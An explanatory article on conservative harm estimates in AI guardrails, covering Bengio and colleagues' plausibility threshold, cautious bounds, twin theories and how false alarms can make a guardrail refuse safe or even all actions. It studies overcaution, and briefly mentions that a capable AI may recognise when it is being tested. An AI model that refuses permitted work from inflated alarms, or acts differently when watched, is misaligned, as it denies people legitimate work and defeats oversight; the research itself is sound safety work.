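# Overcaution and the plausibility threshold in conservative estimates of harm

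## How a cautious harm estimate works

In AI safety, a conservative estimate of harm is an estimate of the probability that an action will do damage, designed to err on the high side. Its main proposed use is in a *guardrail*, which checks each action an AI system proposes and allows or refuses it based on that estimate. Because the estimate errs high, the guardrail will sometimes refuse safe actions. *Overcaution* refers both to how far the estimate exceeds the true probability of harm and to the refusals of safe actions that result.

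The main design discussed here comes from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and six co-authors. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) asked whether a system can put an upper bound on the risk of its next action without knowing which account of the world is correct. They published the paper at the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence in July 2025.

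Bengio argues in *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* that even thorough testing before release can't replace checking every action, because tests are only spot checks. They can reveal problems, but passing them proves little, since conditions in use may differ from those in the test and a capable system may recognise that it is being tested. A guardrail has the narrower task of judging only the action in front of it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" for this task. Such a system would explain and predict the world without pursuing goals in it, and could screen the actions of another, less trustworthy AI.

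### Theories and their weights

A *theory* here is a complete probabilistic model of how observations arise. Given all observations so far, it assigns a probability to each possible next observation. The *true theory* is the one that generates the observations. The system is not told which theory is true, so it divides probability among many candidates.

Each candidate theory starts with a *prior*, its weight before any evidence. One way to set priors is to favour simplicity. Bengio, in *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, suggests writing theories as computer programs and giving a program of length L bits a prior proportional to 2 to the power −L, so that a theory ten bits longer than another starts with about a thousandth of its weight. Evidence then turns the prior into a *posterior*. By Bayes' rule, a theory's posterior is proportional to its prior multiplied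 by the probability it gave to the observed data.

Suppose two theories of a chemical process have equal priors of 50 per cent. The process overheats in 1 run out of 100 under the first theory and in 1 run out of 2 under the second. The probability of five runs without overheating is about 0.95 under the first theory and about 0.03 under the second, so after five such runs the posterior of the second theory drops to roughly 3 per cent. The second theory is now unlikely, but five runs are far too few to rule it out.

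The estimate represents harm as a variable, H, which equals 1 if the harm occurs and 0 if it does not. Each theory assigns a probability of harm to every proposed action. In the simplest case, this combines the probability that the action leads to each possible next state of the world with the probability that the state counts as harmful. The definition of harm can also be uncertain. If developers describe harm in ordinary language, two theories may predict the same physical consequences of an action but differ on whether the result fits the description. Bengio and colleagues assume that the posterior includes this uncertainty along with all other kinds.

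### The committee

Bengio and colleagues introduce their central idea by imagining a committee of wise people. Each member holds a theory of the world. All the theories fit the available data equally well, and one is correct, but nobody knows which. When someone proposes an action, each member states a probability that it will cause harm.

The committee could take a vote by averaging its members' answers. This works if most members agree with the one who is right, but it can fail badly if that member is in the minority. Suppose nine of ten members put the probability of harm at 1 per cent and the tenth puts it at 60 per cent. The average is 6.9 per cent, which understates the danger almost ninefold if the tenth member's theory is true.

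Alternatively, the committee could adopt the highest answer any member gives. One member is correct, so the highest answer is at least as high as the correct one, and the committee doesn't need to know who is correct. In the example, it would use 60 per cent. If one of the other nine members was right, that estimate overstates the danger sixtyfold, and the committee may well have turned down a harmless proposal.

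Unlike the committee members, real theories differ in how well they fit the data, and there is no fixed list of them. The method needs a rule for which theories to include, because if it includes every program one could write, some will predict disaster from any action, and the highest estimate of the probability of harm will always be close to 1.

### Which theories count as plausible

The rule uses a number between 0 and 1, the *plausibility threshold*, written α. Rank all theories by posterior, largest first. Keep a theory if its posterior is at least α times the summed posterior of itself and all the theories ranked above it. With p₁, p₂, p₃ and so on for the ranked posteriors, the theory in place n passes if

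pₙ ≥ α × (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ).

The theories that pass form the *plausible set*. The *cautious bound* for an action is the highest probability of harm that any theory in the plausible set gives it.

A plain cut-off, which would keep every theory whose posterior is at least α, can exclude every theory when belief is spread thinly. If a thousand theories each have a posterior of 0.001, a plain cut-off at 0.01 keeps none of them, and the guardrail has no theories to use. The relative rule at the same α keeps a hundred (ties in the ranking can be broken in any way). The top-ranked theory always passes, because it is compared only with itself. So does every theory with a posterior of α or more, because the sum in brackets never exceeds 1. Posteriors never increase down the ranking, while the sum grows, so the plausible set is always an unbroken run from the top. It contains at most 1/α theories,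 since the theory in place n has at most 1/n of the sum. At α = 1, only the top-ranked theory is left.

Before the guardrail, *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) used the same definition for a system that learns to copy a human demonstrator. The theories in that paper are models of the demonstrator. The system takes each action with the lowest probability that any plausible model gives it, and lets the human decide with the remaining probability. The guardrail instead uses the highest probability of harm that any plausible theory gives.

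### The guarantee

Proposition 4.5 of the 2024 paper is the main result about the cautious bound. The *failure probability* δ is the accepted chance that the true theory drops out of the plausible set at some time. If α is smaller than δ times the prior of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the cautious bound is never below the true probability of harm, at any moment or for any action the system might consider. The failure probability therefore applies to the whole run and does not build up from one decision to the next.

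When the true theory generates the data, the reciprocal of its posterior does not rise on average from one observation to the next, so the chance that it ever grows by a factor of 1/δ is at most δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, therefore, the posterior of the true theory always stays at or above δ times its prior. This is more than α, so the true theory stays in the plausible set, and the harm it predicts is no more than the maximum over that set.

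This argument does not require the observations to be independent of one another or to come from an unchanging source. That matters for a system that acts, because its actions change what it sees next. For independent observations, Bengio and colleagues prove a separate result that does not need α. The posterior then converges on the true theory, and after enough data the user can take the theory with the largest product of posterior and harm probability and use its harm probability as the bound. The user cannot tell from the proposition when enough data has arrived.

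Proposition 4.5 holds only if the true theory is among the candidates with a prior above zero and α is low enough. Both conditions are demanding, and Cohen and colleagues name them as the main weakness of their own results, which include an earlier theorem that the true theory stays in the plausible set with probability at least 1 − α/prior. The second condition can require a very small α. If the true theory began with a prior of one in a million and the accepted failure probability is 1 per cent, α must be below one in a hundred million, and the plausible set may then contain millions of theories. Nobody running the system knows that prior, so in practice the choice of α rests on a guess about it.

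### Two settings, α and C

The guardrail refuses an action if the cautious bound exceeds the *harm tolerance* C, the highest estimated probability of harm it allows.

The plausibility threshold α determines which theories are considered, so choosing it is a question about evidence. The harm tolerance C sets how much predicted harm is acceptable. That depends on the stakes, so a hospital and a toy factory might use the same α but very different values of C. With both set, the guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the guardrail never allows an action whose true probability of harm is above C. This limit applies to each action separately, so a C that looks modest for a single decision may be dangerously high for a long series of them. If every action has a 0.1 probability of harm, for example, the chance of at least one harm in 25 actions is about 93 per cent.

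The plausibility threshold α and the harm limit C are easy to confuse. Bengio's February 2024 sketch of the idea applied a single threshold to the product of a theory's posterior and its probability of harm. On that test, a theory with posterior 0.3 that gives harm a probability of 0.01 scores the same as a theory with posterior 0.01 that gives harm a probability of 0.3. The first theory is fairly credible and implies that the action is nearly safe, while the second is unlikely and implies that it is dangerous, so people may reasonably want to treat them differently. The notation adds to the confusion. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) defines a guardrail that also has a threshold called α, but that α limits how far an output may raise the predicted odds of harm, which is the role of C here. The guardrail has no plausible set and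 instead uses the *posterior average*, the probability of harm averaged over all theories with each weighted by its posterior.

### A worked example

Four theories remain in play, and the system is considering one action.

| Theory | Posterior | Share of the sum down to its rank | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 1 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 0.09 | 0.091 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.0099 | 0.0099 | 0.3 |
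| 4 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.95 |

The third column is the figure to compare with α. Theory 2, for instance, has a posterior of 0.09 out of a running total of 0.99, a share of about 0.091, so it fails at α = 0.1 and passes at α = 0.05. With a harm tolerance of C = 0.05, four choices of α give these results:

| α | Plausible set | Cautious bound | Guardrail's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | theory 1 | 0.001 | allow |
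| 0.05 | theories 1 and 2 | 0.02 | allow |
| 0.005 | theories 1 to 3 | 0.3 | refuse |
| 0.00005 | all four | 0.95 | refuse |

The evidence and the action are the same in every row, but the bound varies by a factor of 950. The posterior average, which does not depend on α, is about 0.006, and a guardrail that used it would easily allow the action. Theory 4 adds less than 0.0001 to that average, but it alone determines the bound in the last row.

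The row that the guarantee calls for depends on the priors and the accepted failure probability. Suppose the four theories started with equal priors of 0.25. With an accepted failure probability of 5 per cent, α must be below 0.05 × 0.25 = 0.0125. A value of 0.012 admits theories 1 and 2, so the bound is 0.02 and the guardrail allows the action. If the accepted failure probability is lowered to 1 per cent, α must be below 0.0025. This admits theory 3 as well, which raises the bound to 0.3, and the guardrail blocks the action. Whether blocking it is a mistake depends on which theory is true, which the system cannot observe. If theory 1 is true, the action had only a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing harm, but if theory 3 is true, the guardrail has prevented a seriously risky action that the looser setting would have allowed as part of its 5 per cent allowance for failure.

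The same figures show why Bengio and colleagues use a plausible set. A weaker bound, which they also prove, does not need the set. It is the largest product of posterior and harm probability over all theories, divided by δ times the prior of the true theory, where δ is the failure probability. Here the largest product is 0.00297, from theory 3. When δ is 5 per cent, the weaker bound is about 0.24, twelve times the 0.02 that the plausible set gives. When δ is 1 per cent, it is about 1.19, which is useless as a limit because no probability exceeds 1. The tighter bound is harder to compute, because approximating the plausible set is much more difficult than approximating the posterior alone.

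### No limit on the other side

Proposition 4.5 protects against underestimating harm but not against overestimating it. A guardrail that reported a probability of harm of 1 for every action would satisfy the inequality and allow nothing. This one-sidedness is deliberate. Bengio argues that leaving out a theory that deserves weight is the more serious error, because the system may then be confidently wrong about harm, while including a false theory only makes it more cautious than it should be.

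The 2024 paper leaves open how overcautious the estimate can be. "Upper-bounding overcautiousness" is the first of its six open problems, and Bengio's own account of the work also puts it first. Bengio and colleagues note that some simple theories may fit even an arbitrarily large body of data and still rate harmless actions as harmful, so more observations need not rule them out. They ask whether one can avoid underestimating the probability of harm without massively overestimating it, and whether one can bound how much an agent loses by avoiding harms that only false theories predict.

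## Why a few alarming theories can block almost every action

The guarantee does not limit how high the cautious bound can go, and taking the maximum over many theories pushes it up. In the extreme case, called *precautionary paralysis*, the guardrail blocks all or nearly all actions, although most of them are safe. This can happen even when the calculations are correct, and more data does not always fix it.

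### One theory is enough for a refusal

The cautious bound is the highest estimate of harm from any theory in the plausible set, so a single theory with a high enough estimate can block an action, however low its posterior. In the earlier example with four theories, theory 4 alone set the bound, with a posterior of 0.0001.

Adding a theory to the plausible set either raises the cautious bound or leaves it unchanged, so a thousand theories under which an action is safe do not offset one that puts the probability of harm at 0.06. Lowering α adds theories to the set, so it can lengthen the list of refused actions but never shorten it.

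### Ten actions and ten theories

A theory can help block every action even if it rates only some of them as dangerous. Suppose a system can take ten actions, and ten theories remain, each with a posterior of 0.1. Theory 1 gives action 1 a 0.4 probability of harm and every other action 0.001. Theory 2 does the same for action 2, and so on up to theory 10. The harm tolerance is 0.05.

The guardrail would allow nine of the ten actions if it used any one of these theories alone, though which nine depends on the theory. With all ten theories in the plausible set, every action has a 0.4 probability of harm under one of them, so the guardrail refuses all ten. One of the theories is true, so nine of the ten refusals are mistakes.

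Raising α frees some actions, at a price:

| α | Theories in the plausible set | Actions allowed | Chance that the risky action is among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 5 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 8 | 80% |
| 1 | 1 | 9 | 90% |

The theories all have equal posteriors, so in the lower rows an arbitrary tie-break determines which theories remain and which actions the guardrail allows. A guardrail that used the posterior average would estimate the harm of every action at about 0.041 and allow all ten, including the risky one.

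With more theories, each one can forbid far fewer actions and together they can still block almost every action. If each of 500 theories independently forbids a random 1 per cent of actions, only about 0.7 per cent of actions remain allowed, because 0.99 to the power 500 is about 0.007. Real theories overlap more than this, since most of them include many of the same dangers, and this leaves more actions allowed. But the guarantee can require small values of α, which may admit millions of theories.

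### How false alarms get their weight

A false theory can block an action only if its posterior is high enough to pass the threshold. The simplicity prior helps some alarming theories pass because it gives shorter theories more weight, and an alarming theory can be very short. "Any action never tried before causes disaster" takes fewer words than a rule that names one chemical and the temperature at which it explodes. A prior that favours short programs may therefore favour sweeping alarms, which block more actions, over narrow ones.

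Bengio notes that a program can specify a theory more briefly if people have already written it down, because the program only has to point to the theory's place in the body of human knowledge. He counts this as an advantage, since the system would then be unlikely to overlook a danger that people have foreseen. But the same is true of published false alarms. Bengio expects theories that contradict the data, including conspiracy theories, to be ruled out. This is a good answer when a theory makes predictions that the system can check, but an alarm about something nobody has tried makes no such prediction.

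### A twin of the true theory

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, showed how to build an alarming theory of this kind from the true one. They studied a reinforcement learner, an agent that tries to collect as much reward as possible and receives a reward between 0 and 1 after each action. Earlier researchers had designed agents that maximise the worst-case return, but according to Cohen and Hutter, Gaskett found in 2003 that such extreme pessimism did more harm than good.

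Their own agent ranks its theories by posterior probability and considers only the most probable ones, adding them in order until their combined probability exceeds β. It then picks the course of action with the highest worst-case expected reward across those theories. Raising β makes the agent consider more theories, which is the opposite of the effect of raising α. The agent can also hand a decision to a *mentor*, a trusted person or policy.

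For any event E that has never happened, such as the agent pressing a certain button, the *twin theory* exactly matches the true theory until E happens, then predicts zero reward forever.

Until E happens, both theories give the same probability to every observation. Bayes' rule therefore multiplies both weights by the same factor each time, and the ratio between them never moves:

posterior of the twin = c × posterior of the true theory,

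where c is the prior of the twin divided by the prior of the true theory. Suppose the true theory starts at 0.1 and the twin at a millionth of that, so c = 10⁻⁶. If evidence lifts the true theory from 0.1 to nearly 1, it also lifts the twin tenfold, from 10⁻⁷ to nearly 10⁻⁶. A million more observations of ordinary life will not separate the two. Only E can do that, and a single positive reward afterwards would bring the posterior of the twin to zero.

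Designers cannot easily keep twins out of the set of theories an agent considers. Cohen and Hutter let the agent consider every theory that a computer can run within set limits on time and memory. The twin's program is the true theory's program plus a check for whether E has happened. They choose the limits so that a simple enough check always fits. An agent that can consider the true theory can therefore also consider its twin for every sufficiently simple E.

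### Respecting precedent

Cohen and Hutter use the twin as a safety device. When the agent's set includes the twin, causing E has a worst-case reward of zero. The agent then chooses some other course with a worst case above zero, or asks the mentor if there is none. Their Theorem 11, which they call "Probably Respecting Precedent", says that with probability at least

1 − (1 − β) / (c × w)

the agent never causes E for the first time, where w is the prior of the true theory. If E ever does happen, the mentor took the action that caused it.

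Like the guardrail's guarantee, the proof starts from the fact that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior of the true theory never falls below δ × w. The twin's posterior then never falls below c × δ × w. Together, the theories that the agent leaves out hold less than 1 − β of the posterior. If 1 − β is no larger than c × δ × w, the twin's posterior is too large for the twin to be one of them.

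With w = 0.1, c = 10⁻⁶ and an accepted failure probability of 1 per cent, 1 − β has to be 10⁻⁶ × 0.01 × 0.1 = 10⁻⁹, so the agent must consider enough theories to cover all but a billionth of its posterior. Even at β = 0.99, the formula gives a probability of about minus 100,000, so the theorem gives no guarantee. A more complicated event has a twin with a smaller prior, so the agent must cover even more of the posterior. If c is 10⁻¹², it can leave out only 10⁻¹⁵.

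Cohen and Hutter point out that the factor w is less of a problem than it looks, because the mentor could act alone for a long period at the start and the resulting posterior could become the new prior. In the example, this might raise w from 0.1 to nearly 1 and relax the coverage needed from all but 10⁻⁹ to all but 10⁻⁸. This initial period would not help with c. The ratio between the twin and the true theory stays fixed through the mentor's actions too, unless the mentor causes E.

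### Harmless firsts

The proof does not require E to be bad. Cohen and Hutter see this as the method's attraction, because the agent avoids catastrophes that its designers never thought to define. But the twin for "the agent releases a toxic gas" works in the same way as the twin for "the agent opens the blue cabinet". If the two events are equally simple to describe, an agent cautious enough to be sure of avoiding the gas will also leave the cabinet shut until the mentor opens it.

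Cohen and Hutter observe that an agent in a complex environment hardly ever meets exactly the same state twice. Almost any action is therefore new under some description. Most actions remain allowed because that description is too long for an alarming theory based on it to carry much weight.

The same construction applies to a guardrail if the twin predicts harm instead of zero reward. Such a twin matches the true theory on everything observed so far but assigns one untried action a harm probability of 1. If the twin passes the plausibility threshold, the cautious bound for that action is 1.

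Suppose the true theory is a program of L bits, with a simplicity prior of 2⁻ᴸ, and the accepted failure probability is 1 per cent, so the threshold α must be below 2⁻ᴸ/100. A twin that adds an alarm of k bits has 2⁻ᵏ times the posterior of the true theory. Once the true theory reaches a posterior of 1 per cent, every twin whose alarm is L bits or shorter passes the threshold. An alarm can therefore block an action even if it takes as many bits to write as the true theory. If the true theory has a prior of about one in a million, L is about 20, and there are about a million strings of 20 bits. Most would be meaningless as alarms, but a small fraction would be enough to block many actions.

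Unlike Theorem 11, the guardrail's guarantee holds even if the twin is not in the set. A designer who knew that the true theory had a prior of 0.1 could set α just under 0.001, which would exclude the one-in-a-million twin. But nobody knows that prior, so a designer who wants the guarantee has to choose a much lower α to be safe, and the resulting set includes the twins.

An agent that averages over theories can freeze as well, but the alarming theory must carry far more weight. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, studied AIXI, an idealised agent that maximises its expected reward averaged over all computable environments. They picked an arbitrary computable policy and built an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy but gives zero reward forever after the first departure from it. They then chose a prior that puts most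 of its weight on this environment, 99 per cent in one version. The weight stays at 99 per cent for as long as the agent complies, because compliance produces no evidence against the environment. AIXI will then follow the policy, however foolish, as long as it expects a reward above 0.01 from doing so, on a scale from 0 to 1. Leike and Hutter call this a "dogmatic prior". *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) extends the construction by giving every environment its own copy that punishes departures from the policy.

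AIXI freezes only under a prior designed to make it freeze. An agent that plans for the worst case acts on the maximum estimate of harm across theories, so it can freeze because of one alarming twin of the true theory, even if the twin has only a millionth of the true theory's weight. An ordinary simplicity prior will include such a twin.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that exploration can ease this problem for AIXI. In Thompson sampling, for instance, the agent draws a theory at random from its posterior and acts on it for a while. A guardrail cannot use this remedy freely, because testing the twin requires taking the action that the twin predicts will be harmful. If the twin is the true theory, the test will cause that harm.

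Twins also arise without anyone constructing them. Bengio cites a standard result that even unlimited observational data can fit several causal models when the data do not cover every possible intervention. For example, records from a tank might show that pressure and temperature rise together. Raising the pressure may heat the tank, or heat may raise the pressure. Both models can fit the records equally well, but they predict different results when the system itself raises the pressure.

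### Harm that nobody records

The twin for an event E lasts only until someone causes E, but other twins remain even after that. Bengio and colleagues allow for cases in which harm depends on the state of the world but cannot be read off from any observation. For example, a language model might judge which states count as harmful. Two theories can then give the same probability to every possible observation and still differ about harm. The convergence result for independent observations excludes such pairs because it assumes that any two theories make different predictions about the data, but Proposition 4.5 allows them.

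Bengio and colleagues give an example in which the more alarming theory is the true one. Under the true theory, H equals 1 when harm has occurred. Under a rival, H equals 1 when the records show harm. While the recording works properly, the two theories make the same predictions, so the ratio of their posteriors stays equal to the ratio of their priors. The data are the records, so if the recording ever fails, the data will match the rival's predictions and the true theory will lose weight, perhaps dramatically. The evidence will therefore never favour the true theory over the rival. A low α helps because, as α approaches zero, the probability that both theories remain in the plausible set until the recording first fails approaches 1. If the true theory counts tampering with the records as harm, the guardrail can then block the first attempt to tamper with them.

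By the same arithmetic, a false alarm can remain plausible. Suppose a chemical plant has a gas detector. Under one theory, gas escapes only when the detector registers it. Under a second theory, the detector's readings would be the same, but one run in five releases gas that the detector cannot register. After 10,000 runs without a reading, the log is equally probable under both theories. If the second theory started with a thousandth of the weight of the first, it still has a thousandth. At α = 0.0005 it stays in the plausible set, so the cautious bound for the next run is at least 0.2. The theory of frequent overheating lost its weight after a few clean runs only because overheating would have shown up in the observations.

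A theory that predicts unrecorded harm can therefore block routine actions as well as new ones, and repeating an action safely does not rule the theory out. A designer cannot simply make the guardrail ignore such theories, because in the tampering example the true theory is one of them, and the data cannot distinguish it from a false one.

### When the guardrail refuses everything

A system still needs a rule for what to do when no action passes. In simulations by Bengio and colleagues, the episode ends. Cohen and Hutter's agent turns to its mentor whenever every course of action has a worst-case reward of zero. They prove that this happens only finitely many times, assuming the true rewards never fall below some fixed positive amount. In the guardrail Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2026, the system withholds its output, which can trigger a fallback policy meant to be safe.

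All three arrangements depend on an exit that does no harm. A simulation has one, but a car on a motorway or a ventilator in a hospital may not. Doing nothing also has consequences, and a theory can predict harm from it as easily as from anything else. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made this objection to precautionary rules in general. If the system has never been inactive for an hour, there is a twin theory in which an hour of inactivity brings disaster.

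Suppose a system controls a cooling pump, and its guardrail has a harm tolerance of 0.05. One theory in the plausible set gives a 0.3 probability that a pipe will crack if the pump keeps running. Another gives a 0.3 probability that the tank will overheat if the pump stops. Both probabilities exceed the tolerance, so the guardrail blocks both running the pump and stopping it. The pump has to be either on or off, so it stays in whatever state it was already in, regardless of the probabilities.

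The 2026 design partly addresses this difficulty by measuring harm relative to abstaining. It blocks an action only when the log odds of harm from acting exceed the log odds of harm from abstaining by too much. An action with a 0.2 probability of harm can then pass if abstaining carries a probability of 0.3, although both would fail an absolute limit of 0.05. But the test can never reject abstaining, however dangerous it is, because abstaining is the baseline and its excess is always zero. The designers still have to find a safe fallback, and each position of the pump's switch is dangerous under one of the two theories.

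## The view that evidence will remove the false alarms

One view is that designers should set α very low, accept that the guardrail will be overcautious at first, and rely on data to eliminate the false theories behind the unnecessary refusals. Bengio made the main argument for this in February 2024. It rests on the claims that wrongly including a theory is a much smaller error than wrongly leaving one out, and that the set of theories that fit the data shrinks quickly as data accumulate.

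### Why a false theory seems the smaller error

Bengio expects a neural network to estimate the posterior, because calculating it exactly is impractical for a large collection of theories. The network's estimate of a theory's weight may be slightly off, far too high, or close to zero when it should be high. Developers can estimate the size of the slight errors from the training error and widen their margins to match. An estimate that is far too high causes needless refusals at worst, but one that is far too low can hide a real danger.

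A missing theory is also harder to find than one with too much weight. Developers can catch theories that have too much weight by drawing theories from the network, checking each one against the data, and training the network to give less weight to any that fit badly. This check can't reveal a missing theory, because the network almost never produces it. Bengio therefore proposes also drawing theories from a second, more exploratory model. The search is only among theories, so nobody has to try a risky action in the world.

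These are good reasons to tolerate extra theories, but the check only catches theories that contradict the data. A twin theory fits all the data so far, so it would be in the plausible set even if the network calculated the posterior perfectly. A wider search for theories also tends to enlarge the set. Any reduction in overcaution has to come from new data.

### How fast a false theory drops out

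Bengio writes that the set of compatible theories tends to shrink "exponentially, in general". For independent observations, a formula in the 2024 paper makes it possible to work out how fast. It uses the *Kullback-Leibler divergence*, a measure of how far a rival theory's predictions are from those of the true theory. If the true theory gives outcome x the probability p(x) and the rival gives it q(x), the divergence is

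k = the sum, over all outcomes x, of p(x) × ln(p(x)/q(x)).

The quantity k is zero if the two theories give every outcome the same probability, and positive otherwise. If the chemical process from earlier overheats in 1 run out of 100 under the true theory and 1 run out of 2 under the rival, then k = 0.01 × ln(0.01/0.5) + 0.99 × ln(0.99/0.5), which is about 0.64.

The log-odds of the true theory over the rival are the natural logarithm of the ratio of their posteriors. Bengio and colleagues show that each observation raises these log-odds by k on average. They do not derive a rate for the plausible set, so the figures below are an illustration built on their formula. If the two theories have equal priors, the log-odds start at zero and average k × t after t observations. The rival's posterior is then about e⁻ᵏᵗ times that of the true theory. Once the true theory holds nearly all the posterior,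 the rival leaves the plausible set when this ratio falls below α, which takes about

t = ln(1/α) / k

observations. At α = 10⁻⁸, ln(1/α) is about 18.4, so the rival lasts about 29 runs.

Many alarming theories take longer to refute because they differ from the true theory only in unusual circumstances. Suppose one such theory predicts frequent overheating with a rare feedstock and agrees with the true theory about everything else. Only runs with that feedstock can distinguish the two theories, so k is proportional to how often those runs happen.

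| Runs that use the rare feedstock | k | Runs until the rival leaves at α = 10⁻⁸ | The same at α = 10⁻⁹ |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.64 | 29 | 33 |
| About 1 in 64 | 0.01 | 1,840 | 2,070 |
| About 1 in 6,400 | 0.0001 | 184,000 | 207,000 |

The last two columns contain the best argument for a very low threshold. Dividing α by ten adds only 2.3/k observations, which is 230 on top of 1,840 when k is 0.01. Lowering α from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻¹⁶ doubles the wait, but the guarantee then covers a true theory whose prior is a hundred million times smaller. Designers don't know that prior, so they may well think the longer wait is worthwhile.

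If a rival's prior is r times that of the true theory, removing it takes ln(r)/k more observations than if the priors were equal. A simplicity prior may give a short, sweeping alarm 100,000 times the weight of a long and accurate theory. At k = 0.01 and α = 10⁻⁸, this raises the number of observations needed from 1,840 to about 2,990.

These are averages, and chance can make the actual date much earlier or later. In the feedstock example, 27 informative runs without overheating are enough to remove the rival. But even under the true theory the process overheats once in 100 runs, and a single overheating cancels the evidence from nearly six clean runs. Bad luck can also bring a removed rival back into the set. Because the cautious bound is a maximum, it stays high until the last alarming theory is removed. With many rivals, the ones with the smallest k usually determine how long that takes.

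A cleverer analysis of the same data would not be much faster. *On Stopping Times of Power-one Sequential Tests* (Agrawal, Ram and Ramdas, 2025) studies tests that take observations one at a time and stop when they can reject a hypothesis. It proves that a test needs at least ln(1/ε)/k observations on average if it must eventually reject a false hypothesis but may reject a true one with probability at most ε. When the priors are equal, removing a rival once its odds fall to α is the same as a test that Abraham Wald introduced in 1945, with ε equal to α. Wald's test reaches this minimum as ε approaches zero. A test that must reject a whole family of false theories has to wait for the one closest to the truth, which has the smallest k.

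The calculation also assumes that the true theory is among the candidates. Bengio and colleagues show what can go wrong otherwise, using a fair coin and two candidate theories, one that the coin is biased towards heads and one that it is equally biased towards tails. Both are equally far from the truth, so the log-odds between them drift at random, and each theory keeps moving between almost all the posterior and almost none. If the biases are 60 and 40 per cent, a theory leaves the plausible set at α = 10⁻⁸ once the tosses against it outnumber those for it by 46. It takes about 2,100 tosses on average for one of the theories to leave, and it always comes back. If one of the theories predicts that an action will cause harm, the guardrail will switch between allowing and refusing that action forever.

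### A rule with no cut-off

Proposition 3.3, the 2024 result for independent observations, uses no α and takes its bound from the theory with the largest product of posterior and harm probability. Once the true theory has the largest posterior, another theory can equal or exceed its product only by giving at least as high a probability of harm. The bound is then never below the true probability, but it can be far above it. In the earlier example with four theories, theory 3 has the largest product, so the rule sets the bound at 0.3, even though theory 3's posterior is less than 1 per cent.

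Suppose a false theory is certain that an action will cause harm. Its product is simply its posterior. The product for the true theory is its own posterior multiplied by the true probability of harm. The false theory therefore has the larger product until its odds against the true theory fall below the true probability of harm. If that probability is h and the priors are equal, this takes about ln(1/h)/k observations. With only these two theories and k = 0.01, the bound stays at 1 for this long:

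| True probability of harm | Observations under Proposition 3.3 | Observations with a plausible set at α = 10⁻⁸ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 460 | 1,840 |
| 0.0001 | 920 | 1,840 |
| 10⁻⁸ | 1,840 | 1,840 |
| 10⁻¹² | 2,760 | 1,840 |
| 0 | no limit | 1,840 |

The safer the action is, the longer the false alarm lasts. If the action is completely harmless, the product for the true theory is always zero, so the product for the false theory is larger as long as its posterior is above zero. The false theory may then set the bound forever, even as the evidence against it grows. With the plausible set, the false theory is dropped once its posterior is low enough, however safe the action is.

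Bengio and colleagues found in simulations that a guardrail using Proposition 3.3 was about as conservative as one using the plausible set with a low α. The simulations did not meet the proposition's assumptions, because the observations were not independent and some theories made identical predictions.

### When refusal stops the evidence

The figures for the rare feedstock assume that runs with it continue regardless of the guardrail's output. That is reasonable if other people operate the plant and the system only monitors it. But suppose the guardrail controls the plant, with a harm tolerance of 0.05, and overheating counts as harm. The rival theory gives every run with the rare feedstock a 0.5 probability of overheating, so the guardrail blocks them all, including the roughly 29 that would have been enough to remove the rival. Even if the plant then completes a million ordinary runs,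 k is zero for each of them, so the odds between the theories do not change.

Cohen and Hutter's "Merging of Top Opinions" lemma describes what a cautious system can still learn when predicting a sequence of observations. It takes the top theories, chosen by the same rule as in their agent, and compares each with the true theory by the largest difference between the probabilities the two give to any future event. If the true theory has a prior above zero, then with probability 1 this difference shrinks to zero for all the top theories together. The observations do not have to be independent.

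The proof relies on the fact that, in the long run, each theory either comes to agree with the truth or loses its weight. In the limit, the theories that keep some weight together hold all of it, so the top theories eventually come only from this group. The same reasoning covers a plausible set with a fixed α, because any theory whose weight shrinks to zero eventually leaves the set.

An agent's observations depend on its actions, so the lemma shows only that the top theories come to agree about what will happen if the agent keeps behaving as it does. This does not prove that false alarms always disappear. The theories may all correctly predict the results of leaving the rare feedstock in storage and still disagree about the results of using it. Cohen and Hutter extend the result to other behaviour that the agent follows with at least some minimum probability. This can include the mentor's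 behaviour, if the agent keeps handing over decisions often enough, but not actions that neither the agent nor the mentor ever takes.

This creates a loop in which the false theory leads the guardrail to refuse the action, nobody makes the observation that would refute the theory, and the guardrail refuses again. The argument that a lower α has little downside fails here, because lowering α tenfold adds 2.3/k observations to the wait, which has no finite value when k is zero. A lower α also admits more twins, each of which can start another loop. Data should therefore remove false alarms about things the system does regularly or can watch others do, but the argument gives no such assurance about actions the guardrail has always refused.

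### How long learning takes

The merging lemma gives no bound on how long agreement takes. In 2020 Cohen and Hutter knew of no finite-time performance bounds for agents in general environments, except for bounds on how well an agent predicts the results of its own behaviour. Bengio and colleagues omit corrections for finite data from their 2026 paper. Its safety guarantee is relative to the posterior, and they treat whether the data contain enough information to recognise a given hazard as a separate question.

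*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) derives finite-time bounds for a pessimistic agent that averages over its theories. The true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's theories allow rewards as low as some large negative number. An agent that has come to expect good rewards therefore has little to gain from trying something new and a lot to lose. The agent hands control to a mentor if the value it expects falls to −1 or below.

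One of their results limits how long such an agent can overestimate a danger. At each step, the agent gives some probability to an event, such as a negative reward, happening at the next step. If the event never happens in the true environment, the sum of these probabilities over the agent's whole life is on average at most ln(1/w), where w is the prior of the true theory. If w is one in a million, the average sum is at most 13.8, so the agent can put the probability above 0.05 at no more than 276 steps on average, however long it runs.

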